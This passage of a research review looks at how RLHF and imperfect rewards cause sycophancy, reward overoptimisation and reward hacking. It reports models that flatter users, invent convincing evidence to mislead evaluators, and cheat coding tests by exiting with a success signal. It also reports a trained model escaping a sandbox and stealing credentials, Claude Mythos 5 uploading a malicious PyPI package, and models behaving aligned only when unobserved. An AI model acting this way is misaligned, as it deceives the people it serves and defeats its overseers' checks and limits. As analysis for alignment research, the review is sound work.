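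The grading was also noisy. When two other language models regraded some of the data, any two graders gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for only 71–78% of answers. Random errors like these would make a real gap look smaller. Several of the researchers helped build Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result, though it had the smallest overall gap under all three graders.

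People's ratings of whole assistants show a similar dislike of contradiction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people used one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the uninstructed one and 9% for the most sycophantic.

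Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the uninstructed one. If these ratings are typical, training for user satisfaction would discourage a model from maintaining its position, but wouldn't necessarily make it more sycophantic.

### Training with a biased judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a biased reward affects training, using a language model as the judge instead of people. They used grading instructions (rubrics) for 20 pleasant-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness. None of the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that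 emphasised its opposite.

After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge. The gap between the copies and their opposites was in the expected direction for all 20 values, and grew on average from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to almost 3 at step 1,000.

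This is good causal evidence, because only the rubric differed within each pair. But the researchers picked these values because an earlier screening suggested they would encourage sycophancy. When they drew 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is therefore evidence that particular rewards cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often human raters give such rewards.

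### How optimisation magnifies a preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, gives a mathematical account of when training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. It builds on the formula for the optimal policy, which includes the factor exp(Δr/β).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees 30% of the time. Agreeing gets a reward of 1, correcting the user gets 0, and β is 1. The odds of agreeing start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by e (about 2.72), which raises them to about 1.16, so the trained model agrees about 54% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, training divides the odds by e instead, which lowers them to about 0.16, and the model agrees about 14% of the time. The same optimisation can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on which answer gets the higher reward.

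How much training increases agreement also depends on how often the base model already agrees. A base model that agrees 1% of the time reaches only 2.7% under the reward that favours agreement. The formula for the change contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate, so training has little effect if the base model almost never agrees. Base models' habits therefore affect the outcome of RLHF. Yao and colleagues measured one such habit, a pull towards a claim in the prompt.

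A small bias in people's choices can become a large one in the trained model. In the Bradley–Terry model, a feature that raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression, is worth about 0.24 in reward. If nothing else differs, a model that starts with the feature in 30% of its answers moves to 35% when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, and to 83% when β is 0.1. These values of β are only illustrations, but they show that a six-point effect in the data is compatible with either a slight or a large change in the model.

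Counting raters' choices can even give the wrong answer about whether training will make agreement more or less common. The effect of light optimisation depends on the average reward of each kind of answer, and this depends on log-odds, which give extra weight to near-certain losses. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth is so bad it has a 1% chance. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so light optimisation would make it slightly rarer. The positive gaps in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' table therefore don't guarantee that a reward model trained on those choices would favour agreement.

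Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction again, because a few answers with very high rewards come to dominate. For example, suppose agreeing always earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Agreement then rises from 30% to 31% when β is 5, but falls to 7% when optimisation is stronger, with β at 1.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three open reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake received higher rewards on average. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was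 more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from.

Corrections received higher rewards than agreement on most prompts, so these results don't imply that RLHF usually increases sycophancy. The measured gap may also partly reflect style. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to elicit agreement and corrections, and they acknowledge that the instruction for agreement may have made answers sound more encouraging. The reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

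Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 30%. Such answers are hard to detect reliably during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the remedy in practice.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people who hold a misconception will tend to favour answers that repeat it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, and its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But its overall gap for inappropriate agreement doesn't fit, because it was no larger than the gap in HH-RLHF, whose workers only played the part of users.

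### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also let users rate replies to their own messages. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose training had used these ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a brief first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

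OpenAI's fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more complicated explanation. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and also incorporated memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

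Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users.

The episode makes it plausible that training on users' approval can make a product more sycophantic, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so this deployment alone can't show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal while keeping the other changes, then repeat the test leaving out each of the other changes in turn. OpenAI reported no such runs in its post-mortem. Its explanation also implies that reinforcement learning had been restraining sycophancy before the update through the primary reward signal, but OpenAI did not say how much of that signal came from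 human ratings.

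## What happens when a model is trained hard on an imperfect reward

Researchers, unlike a company updating a product, can hold the reward model fixed and vary only how hard they optimise against it. Measuring true quality at every step is expensive because it takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

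### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

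The proxy and gold scores both rose at first, but with more optimisation the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. These curves show how much optimisation it takes to hack a reward model, whereas Casper and colleagues argued only that an imperfect one can always be hacked.

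Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The change in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much further optimisation reduces that gain. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

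In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. For illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 4.

| Answers drawn (n) | Distance d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | +0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | +1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | +0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

With these constants, six samples give about three-quarters of the possible gain, and it takes 24 million samples to lose all of it. Best-of-n is therefore hard to overdo by accident. Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo, because each step starts from the policy produced by the last one, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But it also needs more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so values of d aren't comparable between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues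 plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be about 1 point above average on the gold model. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises.

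The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They expect such errors to account for most of the β term, though they didn't test this directly.

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

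In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the policy's gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Another safeguard is to collect fresh judgments and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If the reinforcement learning formula holds in every round, splitting the same distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

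### What a synthetic judge cannot show

In this setup, the gold model's score defines what counts as good. If InstructGPT's contractors preferred flattering answers, the gold model probably learned that preference, and a policy that flattered more would appear on the curve as an improvement. The experiment measures errors in copying the raters but not the raters' own errors, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. Shapira and colleagues' theory, by contrast, covers cases where training magnifies raters' real preference for agreement.

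The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

Even so, this is good causal evidence that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model reduces quality. It can't show whether any commercial model was trained past the point where its quality peaked.

### Methods without a separate reward model

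In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The models allowed to drift furthest from the starting model often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it hardly declined.

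Models trained with DPO and similar methods instead of RLHF can still be overoptimised, but the explanation has to differ from Gao and colleagues', because these methods don't use a reward model to score new answers. They adjust the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair, which leaves the probability of every other answer largely unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. A model that always gives the third answer satisfies DPO's objective as well as one that splits its probability between the first two.

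Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. Data also runs into steeply diminishing returns. In this simplified form, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the ceiling by only about 9%.

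Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted very well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. They also used a synthetic judge again, and the formula has not yet been tested with human preferences.

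### Real evaluators who accept more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, evaluators saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the coding task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

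| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Coding, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

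Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by as much as 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for coding. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model missed can't explain the increases. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

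After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the few tests evaluators thought to write. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first one the evaluator tried.

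As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness then improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits matter a great deal because few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument, and the study didn't test longer limits. The models were also small. The listed training inputs for the reading task include the question and the two options but not the passage. If the list is complete, the model had little chance of learning to answer better from the text, and could raise its score more easily by becoming more persuasive. But the paper also describes models quoting selectively from the passage, so the list may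 be incomplete.

The coding result did not come from RLHF in the strict sense, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63), but the training used no human ratings. The reading experiments did use reward models trained on human judgments. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that RLHF can make a model better at misleading people, at least when those people are short of time.

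### Cheating on automatic tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. One cheat was a command that ended the program with a success signal before any test could fail. The reinforcement learning that caused this behavior used automatic tests, so the result is not evidence about training on human approval. The researchers also told the model about the cheats beforehand, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them.

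*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models were told about the cheats only through documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

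The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of misaligned behaviour over a set of tests. After training on the documents, the worst run of the smaller Olmo model reached 12.8%, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The larger Olmo model's rate rose clearly above that of a control given the same reinforcement learning but no way to cheat. The comparison was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also become somewhat more misaligned. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

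In two of the models, training on the documents about cheating increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in theirs. These documents may therefore explain part of the effect in some models. Together, the two studies are good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to broader misalignment, but not that it usually does.

The KL penalty was again a weak safeguard. In one pair of runs, a model trained with the penalty cheated about as often as one trained without it, but more often left the cheating out of its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues treat this as tentative because they compared so few runs.

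In a later, larger test, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they already knew to be exploitable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*). In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, however, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem.

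### Changing what the training rewards

Better training environments might prevent the misconduct that bad ones can teach. Anthropic tested this after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while maintaining in its reasoning that the internet it had access to was simulated. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

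In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic said it had found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding them. Adding certain training environments seemed to help. In one type, Anthropic makes a task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

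To measure the effect, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more of these environments. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same point without the extra environments, scored 4.1. Each average came from only 60 simulated runs, and the scores varied widely.

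Anthropic had tried early forms of these environments before releasing Mythos 5, but suspected they made the model lazy. It trained one version with them and another without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. That version had also been trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which may explain some of its appeal. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake. The decision resembles OpenAI's with GPT-4o, since in both cases people liked the model and the warning signs were weak.

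Reward hacking also seems to have influenced which models attacked in Anthropic's simplified simulation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models tested did so.

Paul Christiano gave a broader warning in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. Field reports that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He also said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

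This concern applies to automatic tests as much as to human ratings, so it isn't specific to RLHF. The experiments support Christiano's premise that models can learn to exploit their scoring. They give much less support to his forecast of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (first lecture, quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), because that risk also depends on how quickly models become more capable and how people respond. He expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), but he gives none of today's approaches, taken alone, more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control.
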